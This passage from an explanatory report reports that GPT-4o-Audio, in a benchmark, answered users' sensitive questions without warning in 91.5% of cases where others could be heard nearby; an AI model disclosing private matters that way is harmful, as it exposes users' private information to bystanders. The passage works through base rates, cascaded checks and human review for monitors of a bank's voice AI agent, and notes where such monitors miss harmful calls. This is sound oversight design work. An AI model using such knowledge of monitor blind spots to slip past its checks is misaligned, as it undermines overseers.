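Suppose one call in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of harmful calls and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In a million calls, 100 are harmful and the monitor catches 90 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless calls, so fewer than one alert in 100 is real.

In general, if π is the share of calls that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, then

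share of alerts that are real = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

The same monitor would be right in 92% of its alerts in a test like TikTok's, where 12% of the items broke the policy on sexual content. The 0.96 precision of GPT-4o's voice classifier also depends on how many of the test clips contained a wrong voice. If half of them did, the classifier flagged about 4% of normal clips, and most of its interruptions in real use would be mistakes.

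An alert from this monitor is therefore not enough to justify ending a call or accusing a customer, but it does justify a second check. The table shows the effect of adding a second check with the same two rates, assuming its mistakes are unrelated to the first check's.

| | Harmful calls | Harmless calls | Share that are harmful | Time to review at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All calls | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% | 83,333 hours |
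| After one check | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 841 hours |
| After two checks | 81 | 100 | 45% | 15 hours |

The assumption can fail if both checks read the same transcript, because a misheard word can cause both to err. Ivry and Watanabe recommend a sensitive judge first, followed by one that ranks the flagged dialogues by severity. This puts the worst cases first, but a second check that uses different evidence should remove more false alarms. For example, a text check that takes little compute could cover every call, and a sound detector and the tool log could then be used to check the calls it flags.

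Human reviewers need the earlier checks too. In *LALM-as-a-Judge*, human raters recognised 97.2% of the unsafe dialogues but also marked 15.3% of the safe ones as unsafe. At those rates, people reviewing all 10,089 alerts would confirm about 87 harmful calls and wrongly confirm about 1,530 harmless ones. Reviewers in practice may do better, because most of the dialogues in that study were unsafe and the raters may have come to expect harm.

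Monitoring only the calls where the harm could occur also helps. If all 100 harmful calls involve a money transfer and only 2% of calls do, the bank can run the monitor on those 20,000 calls alone. It would still catch 90 harmful calls but would raise only 199 false alarms, so almost a third of its alerts would be real. This is a strong practical reason to select calls by the agent's actions when the harm requires an action.

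None of these stages recovers the 10 harmful calls that the first check missed. They are among about 990,000 unflagged calls, so a random sample of 1,000 has about a 1% chance of including any of them. To measure what the monitor misses, the bank has to place test calls whose content it already knows and look into customer complaints.

### Recordings of people's voices

Removing names and account numbers from a transcript makes the speaker much harder to identify. But a recording with those details removed still contains the voices of the speaker and anyone nearby, and an acquaintance or a voice-matching program may recognise the speaker.

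Sound monitors can add to the privacy risk. AudioGuard's sound detector builds on a network designed to tell speakers apart, so the vectors that help it detect a celebrity's voice could also help someone recognise a customer. A developer can reduce this risk by deleting the vectors and keeping only the detector's label. Before testing GPT-Live on recordings that users had agreed to share, OpenAI checked whether those users had since opted out and took steps to remove personal information. However, a user's permission doesn't count as consent from a friend talking in the background.

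Analysing sound can also protect privacy. In VoxSafeBench, users asked about sensitive matters while other people could be heard nearby. GPT-4o-Audio answered without warning in 91.5% of these cases, and Gemini 3 Pro in 5.8%. A detector for other voices could prompt the bank's agent to ask before reading out a balance.

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats a recording of an identifiable person as personal data, so the bank needs a legal basis for keeping it and has to inform the caller. Stricter rules apply if the bank processes the voice to uniquely identify the person, and the bank then usually needs explicit consent. National laws can add restrictions. In Germany, for example, secretly recording a private conversation can be a crime.

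Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required that people be told when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Organisations that use emotion recognition must also inform the people exposed to it. A monitor that infers distress from a caller's voice may well fall under that rule. Using the same monitor on the bank's call-centre staff could be illegal, because the Act bans inferring emotions from biometric data at work except for medical or safety reasons.

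In the United States, federal wiretap law generally allows recording a call if one party consents, but California and several other states require everyone's consent for confidential calls. A bank that doesn't know where a caller is should therefore announce the recording at the start. Illinois requires private companies to get a written release before collecting a voiceprint, but exempts many financial institutions.

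The duty to disclose the AI is separate from the duty to get consent for recording. Utah's law, as amended in 2025, requires a business to tell customers they are dealing with generative AI if they clearly ask. The Federal Communications Commission ruled in 2024 that AI-generated voices count as artificial voices under the law on robocalls, so outgoing calls that use them generally need prior consent.

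The bank also has to decide how long to keep call recordings. Deleting them quickly protects callers but removes the evidence needed to check a disputed transcript. One compromise is to delete most recordings after a short period and keep the flagged ones longer. With the monitor in the example, though, 99% of flagged calls would be harmless. If the bank runs the second check before the short period ends, that share falls to 55%.
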